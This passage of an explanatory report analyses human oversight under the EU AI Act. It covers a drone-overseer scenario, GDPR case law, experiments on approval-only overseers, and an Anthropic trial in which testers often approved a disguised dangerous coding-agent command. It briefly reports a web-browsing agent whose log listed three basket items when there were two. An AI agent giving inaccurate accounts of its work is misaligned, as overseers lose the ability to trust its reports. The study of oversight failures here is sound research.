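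The wording supports the first premise. Article 14(1) requires a system that people "can" oversee, and as Wojdyło notes in his In Principle article, the Act does not expressly require providers to build systems that cannot run unsupervised. But a duty about design can still require providers to make oversight possible. If a drone's software leaves overseers no way to prevent a crash whenever the battery runs low, that is a design fault, and the maker can't blame the overseers.

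The second premise is partly correct, because providers have some discretion. Wojdyło accepts that a system may not need to let the overseer decide against using it if its effects are easy to undo. But he thinks the provider must always preserve the purpose of the oversight measures, which includes actual human oversight and the ability to halt the system and to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. A screen whose reject button never averts a crash doesn't let the overseer prevent or reverse those effects. Proportionality can also require more of a provider, since a drone that might fall on a crowd needs more control than one that flies over empty fields.

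On the narrow reading of Article 14(4)(d), an overseer needs only the power to reject a proposal. The article joins "disregard, override or reverse" with "or", and in ordinary language someone who rejects a proposal has disregarded it. However, someone who disregards advice can normally still decide for themselves. A doctor who disregards a suggested diagnosis makes another one, and a bank employee who disregards a credit score can still grant the loan. But when a drone overseer rejects the only available landing, the software determines what happens next. The overseer has arguably handed the decision back to the system instead of disregarding its output. This is probably the best textual argument against the narrow reading, although a court could still take "disregard" literally.

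### The demanding reading

The demanding reading also has three premises:

1. The word "effectively" must add something to "overseen", so a control that makes no difference to the risk does not count.
2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, so the overseer's controls have to serve that aim.
3. The overseer must be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", so controls that work on most flights are not enough.

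The overseer therefore needs an alternative that can change the outcome whenever the system proposes something dangerous. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends much the same for US government agencies: a right to override should be "operationally meaningful, not only formally available". This is a policy recommendation, not an interpretation of EU law.

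One objection to the first premise is that oversight can be effective over time without being effective on every flight. Suppose an overseer can't prevent a crash, but the parcel company grounds its fleet the next morning and the maker corrects the software. Wojdyło thinks the power to intervene or stop in Article 14(4)(e) could be read as a power to correct a faulty system for the future. He doesn't rule out that someone who watches only general trends, not individual cases, could exercise it. This is a good reply to an argument based on "effectively" alone, but it works less well for the power to override in Article 14(4)(d), which expressly concerns particular situations.

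A drone maker could object to the second premise by arguing that giving people more choice sometimes increases risk. If the software is nearly always right about which actions are unsafe, the aim of minimising risk would favour fewer options. This is a strong argument against requiring a full range of options, but the demanding reading doesn't require one, because a reject button that reliably sends the drone to clear ground is a real alternative.

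A different problem with the third premise is that some emergencies have no good way out. If a drone loses two motors above a crowd, no button will help, and perhaps no provider could have built one that would. A strict reading of "in any particular situation" would make nearly every aircraft unlawful. A more sensible version would require the provider to offer a real alternative wherever it could reasonably build one. The provider would have to show that the situation ruled out an alternative, and that it had not left one out to save money or simplify the screen.

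The provider might also be able to offer the choice earlier, for instance by letting the overseer refuse to launch in high wind. But this helps only with dangers that people can foresee. It gives the overseer no more control if the landing site later turns out to be full of children.

The demanding reading requires much less when an output is easy to reverse. Wojdyło thinks it would then be permissible to review only selected results afterwards, such as those that the affected people challenge. If the drone's planning software sends a parcel to the wrong depot, someone can correct it the next day, so nobody needs to be able to intervene before then. But a review the next day can't undo a collision caused by an emergency landing on a motorway.

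### Where a stop control brings the readings together

The two readings differ less than they seem to. Article 14(4)(e) refers to a stop control that halts the system "in a safe state". If the drone has such a control and it works throughout the flight, the overseer already has an alternative that can change the outcome, so the drone passes on both readings, however limited its approve and reject buttons are.

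The narrow and demanding readings differ when the provider leaves out a safe stop or includes a stop that is not always safe. A drone maker might argue that stopping is not "appropriate" for an aircraft. It might also point to the "or" in Article 14(4)(e), which covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it, and claim that the reject button already lets the overseer intervene. A narrow reader could accept both arguments. On the demanding reading, neither is enough if the overseer can choose only between the proposed landing and a likely crash.

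A stop control that works only with a well-charged battery is harder to judge. Someone who reads the law narrowly could point out that the control exists and normally works. On the demanding reading, the maker would have to consider whether it could do better, for example by making the drone hand over the decision earlier, while the drone can still reach clear ground.

### What the two-person rule shows

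Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a face match or other remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This is the Act's only such requirement, and supporters of each reading can cite it.

Under Article 14(5), refusing to confirm a facial recognition match prevents the harm, because the deployer then has to leave a wrongly identified passer-by alone. Someone who reads the oversight requirement narrowly could fairly argue that legislators who trusted the powers to confirm and refuse in such a sensitive area are unlikely to have thought them worthless elsewhere. But the rule doesn't show that refusal is enough when the drone will crash anyway.

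Even at this step, a refusal can do harm. If the system has correctly found a missing child and one reviewer wrongly refuses to confirm the match, the search may take longer. Legislators apparently considered a wrong identification the greater danger, which suggests that they chose the default to prevent it.

The wording also requires more than pressing an approve button. The two people must separately verify and confirm the match, so the second can't just follow the first. Someone who clicks "confirm" without comparing the faces has not verified the match. For the drone, the equivalent would be looking at the landing site, which requires a usable picture of it and enough time.

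The rule gives the narrow reading some support, because expressly requiring human approval for one kind of system implies that the Act doesn't require it in general. Wojdyło draws this conclusion, but adds that systems for assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime also need active human involvement, and that a provider might find an approval requirement necessary for other risky systems. So a drone that lands by itself while a person watches and can divert it at any time would not breach Article 14 merely because nobody had approved the landing.

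### What counts as meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, courts and regulators have more experience with people who merely approve automated decisions. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 already barred courts from basing certain decisions about human behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive generalised the principle in 1995.

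The EU's data protection authorities addressed routine approval in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be meaningful. As Rijo explains, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

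That standard does not rule out every approval-only role, since a caseworker who refuses to cut off someone's benefits has changed the decision. The requirement to consider all the relevant data would be harder to meet with many approval screens, because they show little besides the system's conclusion.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice looked at what happens in practice and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it.

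The SCHUFA judgment suggests that a person's formal freedom to depart from an output may not matter much if they hardly ever use it. The bank is usually free to lend to someone with a poor score, so it has more choice than the drone's overseer. But the case concerned whether the agency's score was a decision, not whether the bank's employees reviewed it properly. It therefore doesn't establish how many options a reviewer needs, or that a high approval rate proves poor oversight. An overseer may approve 99 per cent of landings because the drone is very reliable.

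The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed mere approval more directly in April 2023, when it ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said its staff had been involved in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it also treated some decisions about drivers as automated. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that the review was real, and a log entry naming an employee may not be enough.

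### How far the comparison goes

The GDPR experience is a reasonable guide to interpreting the AI Act. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports that Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher on AI law, recommends taking cues from the GDPR's idea of meaningful involvement. The wording also supports this, since the data protection authorities ask for reviewers with authority and competence, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers with competence, training and authority. It would be odd if "authority" meant real power to change a result under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

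But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about people that rest on their personal data, which an emergency landing normally does not. It is also mainly concerned with whether a human took part in the decision, whereas the AI Act allows a high-risk system to act by itself and requires that people be able to oversee it. If a bank's human review is a formality, Article 22 treats the loan decision as automated, and the bank needs one of the article's exceptions to make it lawfully. A drone maker whose overseers have no real power has a problem with the drone's design and no such exceptions to rely on.

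Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These rights can help someone a week after they are refused a loan, but they would not protect a pedestrian from a falling drone. For physical dangers, Article 14 of the AI Act therefore has to require an opportunity to intervene before the harm occurs.

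Spatola mentions another limit, citing the researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich. They argue that dividing decisions into automated and human ones is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls. A test of meaningful involvement catches the worst rubber-stamping, but it may miss a conscientious reviewer who trusts the machine a little too much.

The EU has not yet amended Article 22. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo, the Commission has tried to change the authorities' reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the bill still had to be negotiated with the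 European Parliament. The UK, by contrast, has replaced its own version of the article. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve special categories of data, such as health data.

### Protection for reviewers who override

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, goes further than the GDPR or the AI Act in protecting overseers. It covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as food delivery apps. These companies must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and the staff must have the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

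Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The protection covers people who oversee the systems that manage platform workers, so a parcel company's drone overseer would not normally have it.

Someone who reads the AI Act narrowly can use the directive to argue that EU legislators protect overseers explicitly when they intend to. They adopted the two laws within months of each other in 2024, and only the directive mentions dismissal. An early leaked draft of the AI Act strengthens this argument, because it would have protected overseers from negative consequences and the final Act does not.

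The opposite argument is that Article 26 already implies this protection. An employee who will lose their job for pressing "reject" has permission to press it, but hardly has the "necessary authority" or "necessary support" to do so. This is plausible for severe or systematic punishment, but it is harder to read those words as banning every disadvantage. Article 26 also gives the overseer no express right to sue an employer who punishes them. National employment law may still protect the overseer, but that protection could differ between member states.

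### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026 discuss human involvement, but mainly to decide whether a system is high-risk in the first place. Under Article 6(3), an AI system listed in Annex III can escape the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
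- It improves the result of something a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files for someone who will assess them.

The provider judges whether its own system qualifies, but must document the assessment and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

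Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't exempt a system from the high-risk class simply by adding a requirement for human involvement, and the section on human involvement does not distinguish by whether the person can overturn the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for human oversight, describes the rule more narrowly, as covering reviewers who have no real power to change the result, which seems to fit the approval-only role. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the draft broadly, but adds that the nature and degree of human involvement can still help a provider argue that its system has only a limited or preparatory function.

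In either version, the passage is about the Article 6(3) exemption, not what makes oversight adequate, so it does not prove that Article 14 prohibits approval-only roles. An overseer's power to overturn every output would not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class.

In its draft, the European Commission does not consider a task preparatory if the system makes a specific recommendation about a case, because the system then plays a decisive role. An approval-only screen always presents a specific recommendation, so a provider couldn't use the preparatory exemption for software that proposes rejecting a benefit claim and lets a caseworker confirm or refuse the proposal.

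The draft also says that "proper" human review, in the condition on past decisions, must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer should consider the elements behind the original human assessment together with the system's result, and the system should both flag a discrepancy and give information about it. A court could borrow this standard for Article 14, although the Commission wrote it for reviews of completed human work, where there is usually plenty of time. The drone's flight software cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption to leave the high-risk class, because the exemption is not open to systems that are high-risk through product safety law.

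The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still describes them as awaiting formal adoption. For Article 14, the Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those could settle, at least for practical purposes, how much choice an overseer needs, but the draft gives no date for them.

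No court can penalise a provider for breaching Article 14 until the duty applies, on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, a judge could at most mention the article in a case about something else. Providers that are now designing oversight screens therefore have to choose an interpretation themselves, and the stricter one is the more cautious choice.

### Five overseers compared

On both readings, the overseer must be a natural person, the Act sets no minimum number of options, and a human does not generally have to approve each output before it takes effect. The readings differ on what the available options must let the overseer do. The table compares the two readings on five versions of the drone's screen, none of which has a separate stop control. In the last two rows, rejecting the proposal sends the drone to a safe landing, so the only new difficulty is the one named.

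| What the overseer has | Narrow reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | Enough | Enough if at least one can avert the danger |
| Two options | Enough | Enough if the second is sometimes the safer one |
| One option plus "reject" | Enough if "reject" counts as intervening | Enough only if rejecting a bad proposal makes things safer |
| One option and seven seconds | Enough if the overseer can interpret the proposal in time | Enough if the overseer can also recognise danger and refuse in time |
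| One option, and the employer punishes refusal | Enough, since the overseer has formal authority | The design may be enough, but the employer probably breaches Article 26 |

Six options will usually satisfy both the narrow and the demanding reading, but the number is not what matters. If the drone can't reach clear ground, flying higher, hovering and turning back may all end in the same crash. A narrow reader would be satisfied that the overseer had six working controls, while a demanding reader would ask whether the maker could have prompted the overseer sooner.

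When there are two options, whether the overseer has a real choice depends on why the second one was included. Suppose the drone can land in a car park or on a school roof. If the car park is usually better but sometimes full of people, the roof is a real alternative. But if the maker has added a landing site the drone could never reach, just so that the screen shows two buttons, the overseer has no more choice than with one option. People who read the law narrowly have trouble objecting to such an addition, which is a good reason to doubt their reading.

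The narrow and demanding readings differ most clearly when the overseer has one option plus "reject". If rejection leads to a safe landing, the overseer has an alternative on either reading. If it leads to a crash as dangerous as the proposed landing, the overseer has still disregarded an output, which satisfies the narrow reading, but could not reduce the risk, as the demanding reading requires. The provider's best defence on the demanding reading would be that nothing better was technically feasible.

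The software that greyed out the other five actions also needs a justification. Wojdyło accepts machines that help people oversee AI systems, for example by supplying information, but not machines that replace the person's own awareness of what the system is doing. Software that removes five options may be helping the overseer if it explains why. Without an explanation, the overseer can't tell whether it has excluded a dangerous action or the only safe one. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher whom Andrews interviewed, includes adjusting a system's risk settings in his basic definition of oversight. The drone's overseer can't do this, even if the filter is obviously too cautious.

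A seven-second time limit can be a problem on both the narrow and the demanding reading. Even on the narrow reading, the provider must enable the overseer to interpret the output correctly, as well as supply buttons that work. On the demanding reading, a safe reject option makes the limit easier to defend, because an overseer in doubt can refuse without having to find a better landing site. That defence requires the overseer to see enough of the situation to have a doubt in the first place.

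An employer may **punish refusal** even when the drone maker has done everything right. The button works, the default is safe, and the overseer has enough time, but they lose their bonus if they press "reject". This problem falls mainly under Article 26, which uses the term "authority" without defining it. The drone maker could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its instructions, as an oversight measure, that deployers must not penalise overseers for rejecting a proposal in good faith. Article 26 would then oblige the parcel company to follow that instruction, even though the Act itself contains no such protection.

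## What happened when a drone overseer was left with one option?

In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers with only one available action saved more drones than overseers with a choice. They also felt less autonomous, found the work less meaningful and felt less responsible when a drone crashed. They saved more drones because the one action was always right, so their accuracy is not evidence that approving a system's proposals makes the system safer. The results on how they felt are more informative.

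Three papers describe the experiment. *Give Me a Choice*, the October 2024 preprint, covers autonomy, motivation and performance. *Don't blame me*, written for a March 2026 workshop, covers responsibility. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), written for the June 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, also covers autonomy and performance. All three use the same 274 people and flights, so they are one piece of evidence.

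### The set-up

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and excluded six (four did not want their data used and two had technical problems). Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, with readings such as its altitude, battery level and distance to the next obstacle. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble because of the weather, a technical fault or an obstacle. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six actions replaced the video: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place.

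Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. They then explained their decision in writing and learned whether they had saved the drone and, if not, why it had crashed.

Each person had six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on their group, and a simulated AI greyed out the rest. On the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

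In the two-option and four-option groups, the researchers kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. The AI therefore removed mainly the actions that few people would have chosen anyway.

### Accuracy and decision time

Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With four groups, the test statistic, H, is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is above about 7.8. The researchers then compared the groups in pairs to find which ones differed.

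| Measure | H | The one-option group compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first nine flights | 128.88 | More accurate than every other group |
| Felt responsibility for the final crash | 98.87 | Less responsible than every other group |
| Felt autonomy | 38.35 | Less autonomous than every other group |
| Task load (mental demand and time pressure) | 30.71 | Lower than with four or six options |
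| Decision time | 28.79 | Faster than every other group |
| Meaningfulness of the work | 15.52 | Less meaningful than with two or six options |

All six results are significant (p ≤ .001). The researchers reported no significant differences between the two-, four- and six-option groups on any of these measures. The number of options had no significant effect on motivation, which they measured by asking whether the task was fun.

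The accuracy gain follows from the design, because someone in the one-option group who ignored the video and pressed the only working button would have saved all nine drones. A drone with no overseer would have done just as well by carrying out the AI's proposal itself. The overseer could only worsen the result, by refusing or running out of time.

People with two options did no better overall than people with six, and the reason is less obvious. The preprint's regression models suggest that fewer options helped at first, when people with two options were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, and people with six were right about a third of the time. By the ninth flight, all three groups with a choice were right about 60 per cent of the time.

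Which wrong actions the AI removes probably explains much of this. If it removes four that hardly anyone would pick and leaves the most tempting one, the decision is almost as hard as before. A drone maker that greys out only the obviously bad actions may gain little safety, even if its software is never wrong about them.

The one-option group took about 4 seconds to decide on the first flight and about 2.9 seconds by the fifth, according to the same models. The two-option group took about 4.5 and 3.2 seconds. Seven seconds was therefore usually enough time to press a button. The one-option group's results can't show whether it was enough time to check a proposal, because there was never a better action to find.

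### Autonomy and meaningfulness over time

Participants rated autonomy and meaningfulness from 1 to 7 after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights. For autonomy, they rated how far the available actions restricted their decisions and whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes. The table shows the averages implied by the preprint's regression models for the two extreme groups.

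| After flight | Autonomy, one option | Autonomy, six options | Meaningfulness, one option | Meaningfulness, six options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 5.05 | 4.86 | 5.36 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 5.05 | 4.72 | 5.43 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 4.79 | 4.53 | 5.38 |

Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects of having only one option grew over time. The gap in meaningfulness between people with one option and people with six widened at every step. But the gap in autonomy roughly doubled by the fifth flight, partly because people with six options came to feel more autonomous, and then stayed about the same.

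The scores after the tenth flight are harder to interpret because everyone had just crashed. This was probably the first crash for most of the one-option group, since their only action had worked nine times in a row. The scores after the ninth flight better reflect the effect of the restriction itself, and by then the gap in meaningfulness had already more than doubled.

The one-option group still rated its autonomy near the middle of the scale and its work as somewhat meaningful. The researchers expect motivation to suffer in the long run, because research on job design links meaningful work to motivation. That is plausible, but ten flights were too short a test to show it, since participants spent only about ten minutes interacting with the system.

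Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a parcel company's staff. The participants were probably beginners at both flying and oversight, and nobody was hurt if they got it wrong. Every flight also ended in an emergency, whereas a real overseer might watch for weeks without one. The researchers didn't test experienced drone pilots or experienced overseers, but they suggest that the pilots might resent the restriction more, since the overseers may be used to stepping in only at certain moments.

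As the preprint describes them, other experiments had similar results on autonomy. In one, by De Vreede and colleagues, people whose AI support was always visible felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose when to see it. In another, by Passalacqua and colleagues, people training for an assembly-line task felt less autonomous and less motivated when a system selected every decision for them.

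Among participants with two or more options, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. The researchers left the one-option group out of this analysis because almost everyone in it was right almost every time.

Success might have produced the feeling of autonomy, so the link between them doesn't show that the feeling improves decisions. Participants learned how each flight had ended, and someone who had just saved several drones had good reason to agree that they could prevent crashes independently. Meaningfulness and motivation had no clear link to accuracy, although people who scored higher on them took slightly longer to decide.

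A later field study suggests that choice alone doesn't make oversight feel worthwhile. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They were mostly satisfied with their freedom to decide how to work, but found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything. The researchers used the feedback to revise the assistant once, in week nine. After that, the tutors better understood what their work was for, but still couldn't tell whether individual comments mattered.

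That study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't establish a cause. But drone overseers may have a similar problem. If the parcel company never tells them what happened after they rejected a landing, giving them six buttons may not be enough to make the job feel meaningful.

### How often did anyone refuse?

Participants almost never rejected every action. According to the preprint, refusing meant waiting and ignoring the recommendation, which would have crashed the drone. Anyone who chose nothing had to give a reason, so the researchers could tell deliberate refusals from missed deadlines.

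In the workshop paper, Faas and colleagues list 22 deliberate refusals in the one-option group, 11 with two options, 6 with four and 11 with six. These add up to 50, but in their discussion they give the total as 44 out of 2,800 decisions and don't explain the difference. The 2,800 also matches the 280 people they recruited, but they analysed only 274, who would have made 2,740 decisions. On any of these counts, people refused less than 2 per cent of the time.

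The one-option group refused most often, 22 times in all, or in about 3 per cent of its decisions. Any refusal on the first nine flights was a mistake, because the proposed action would have saved the drone. On the tenth flight the proposed action was bad, but most of the group did not refuse it. The group had about 70 members, so even if all 22 refusals had come on that flight, more than two thirds would not have deliberately refused.

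Calling this a failure of oversight would be unfair, because the proposed action may have looked plausible and refusing it would have crashed the drone too. The researchers think people seldom refused because refusal was a pseudo-choice. People may also have trusted the system because its only proposal had been right nine times in a row. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no group could land the drone safely by refusing.

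The results don't cover every approval-only role. The one-option group had the worst version, in which the default outcome was always a crash. People who knew that rejecting a proposal would send the drone to clear ground might have felt more autonomous and rejected more proposals.

### Who felt responsible for the crash?

After the final crash, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." The one-option group agreed least. The groups also differed in how much they felt they had caused the crash (H = 58.58) and how well they felt they had understood or foreseen it (H = 18.56), with the one-option group giving lower ratings on both.

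Faas and colleagues interpret this as showing that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody had a meaningful choice on the tenth flight, because even for the people with six options, every option led to a crash. They had seen choices matter on nine earlier flights and may well have thought that another button would have saved the drone, so they probably felt responsible because they appeared to have a choice.

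Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power. By that standard, the one-option group judged its responsibility on that flight correctly, and the other groups overestimated theirs. A company could therefore make its overseers feel more responsible by adding buttons that do nothing useful, so an overseer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that they could have prevented an accident.

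The results are less clear on how participants judged the AI. According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI and its developer did not change with the number of options. The results support this for the developer. But the researchers report a significant difference between the groups in judgments of the AI (H = 11.35), which lay between one option and six. They say only that these judgments "varied more" with one option, so it is unclear whether people who felt less responsible blamed the AI instead.

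Participants in all groups held the AI about as responsible as its developer. The researchers worry about this because most philosophers think only people can be moral agents. An overseer who sees the AI as a moral agent might assume that it has weighed the moral side of landing near a school, when it may only have compared distances and wind speeds.

A small study also found that deciding makes people feel more responsible. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 33 people supervised a simulated ground vehicle while a drone scouted ahead. On one mission they decided whether the vehicle should continue or hand over control, and on the other they could only watch. On average, they rated their responsibility for the outcome at 3.85 out of 7 when they decided and 2.94 when they watched. Their mental workload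 was about the same on both missions.

The thesis suggests that the effect isn't limited to one screen, but it doesn't replicate the drone experiment, because watching is different from approving a single option. Even when the participants made the decisions, their average rating was slightly below the middle of the scale.

### Safety or responsibility?

Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in restricting an overseer's choices. It can make a system safer, but it can also weaken the overseer's moral responsibility, which may be the reason for having a human there at all. In their experiment, accuracy improved only in the group that had lost its choice. They therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight when a system designed for safety leaves the human with no responsibility and gains little from their involvement.

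The dilemma is real for a system as reliable as the one the researchers simulated. If software always finds the right action, every choice it leaves to a person is a chance to make a mistake. But real software sometimes removes the right action or proposes a dangerous one, and the researchers expect overseers to follow many bad recommendations. In those cases, when the overseer is most needed, the one-option design loses its safety advantage.

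Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks, not to preserve responsibility, so a single option with a safe default could serve that aim better than six options. This reasoning doesn't apply to designs like the one in the experiment, where refusing always ended in a crash.

In their preprint, Faas and colleagues suggest that companies might employ overseers who can only approve recommendations because laws such as the AI Act require human overseers for high-risk tasks. They consider this scenario "realistic", but add that legal certainty will come only in the future.

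The paper's legal argument is incomplete for delivery drones, because it relies on the Annex I entry for civil aviation law, which does not make Article 14 apply directly. The paper also gives no example of a drone company whose screen gives the overseer only one option. Its argument is a reasonable prediction of how companies might respond to a duty to have an overseer, but the experiment doesn't test it.

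### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who doesn't feel responsible may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

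One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators were acting on misleading information. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

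Elish finds a similar pattern after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall they should have been able to correct. American news reports emphasised the pilots' confusion. One report mentioned further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

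She also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the standards recognise only the pilot's failure as a malfunction. A drone maker could similarly defend a seven-second screen by saying that the system prompted the overseer for a decision and allowed the full time.

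The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The public and the courts focused mainly on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have learned of the fault from the machine, and that investigators had traced it to the software before the story became widely known. A drone's overseer is in a weaker position, because the log will show that they saw a warning and pressed a button.

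Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence official investigations. She chose her cases because they fit or contrasted with a pattern, so they illustrate it but can't show how common it is.

Experimental evidence on supervised cars supports part of her account. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people online, each of whom judged one of five versions of a crash. In every version, a partly automated car suddenly signalled its driver to take over, and the driver didn't. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, had been distracted by the car's entertainment system for a short or long time, or had let their mind wander.

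Participants blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver less for it. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news.

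Many participants reasoned that the driver had accepted the job of supervising the car and should have done it. That is a fair criticism of someone who decides to read at the wheel, but less fair when the driver's mind wanders, since people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the work. The participants were judging short, invented stories, and most had rarely or never driven such a car, so their views might change with experience.

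The comparison with an approval-only overseer is also limited because these drivers had a steering wheel and brakes. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted the blame to the vehicle or its maker when the driver could not override it. The drone's overseer falls between the two cases, with a reject button but no way to steer. If onlookers consider only whether the overseer had some control, and not whether using it would have helped, they could blame an overseer whose reject button was useless.

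## Do overseers who are free to refuse catch the errors?

Overseers who are free to refuse often miss an AI system's errors. In several recent experiments, people accepted most of the wrong outputs they saw, and in some they did worse than people working without AI. They do better when they can check an output against evidence. Even an overseer who catches few errors can be worth having if errors do serious harm and wrongful refusals do little.

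The drone experiment couldn't test this, because refusing always crashed the drone. Other researchers have given people a refusal that works.

### Approving commands and checking finished work

The largest recent test of something close to an approval-only role comes from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

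Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Developers working on their own projects may well be more careful. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes alone can't explain why the testers got worse.

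In real use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. We can conclude little from that, since most commands are safe. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. People probably rejected some of these plans because they changed their minds, not because they found an error, but they clearly do use a power to refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

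Checking an agent's finished work is also difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and inspect a log of its steps. Even so, one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

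The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study, 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But if a display makes overseers faster and more confident without making them more accurate, people could easily mistake it for an improvement.

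### Nurses, recruiters and lenders

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how misleading predictions affect medical judgment. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* and described it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked with no AI help, a predicted risk of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

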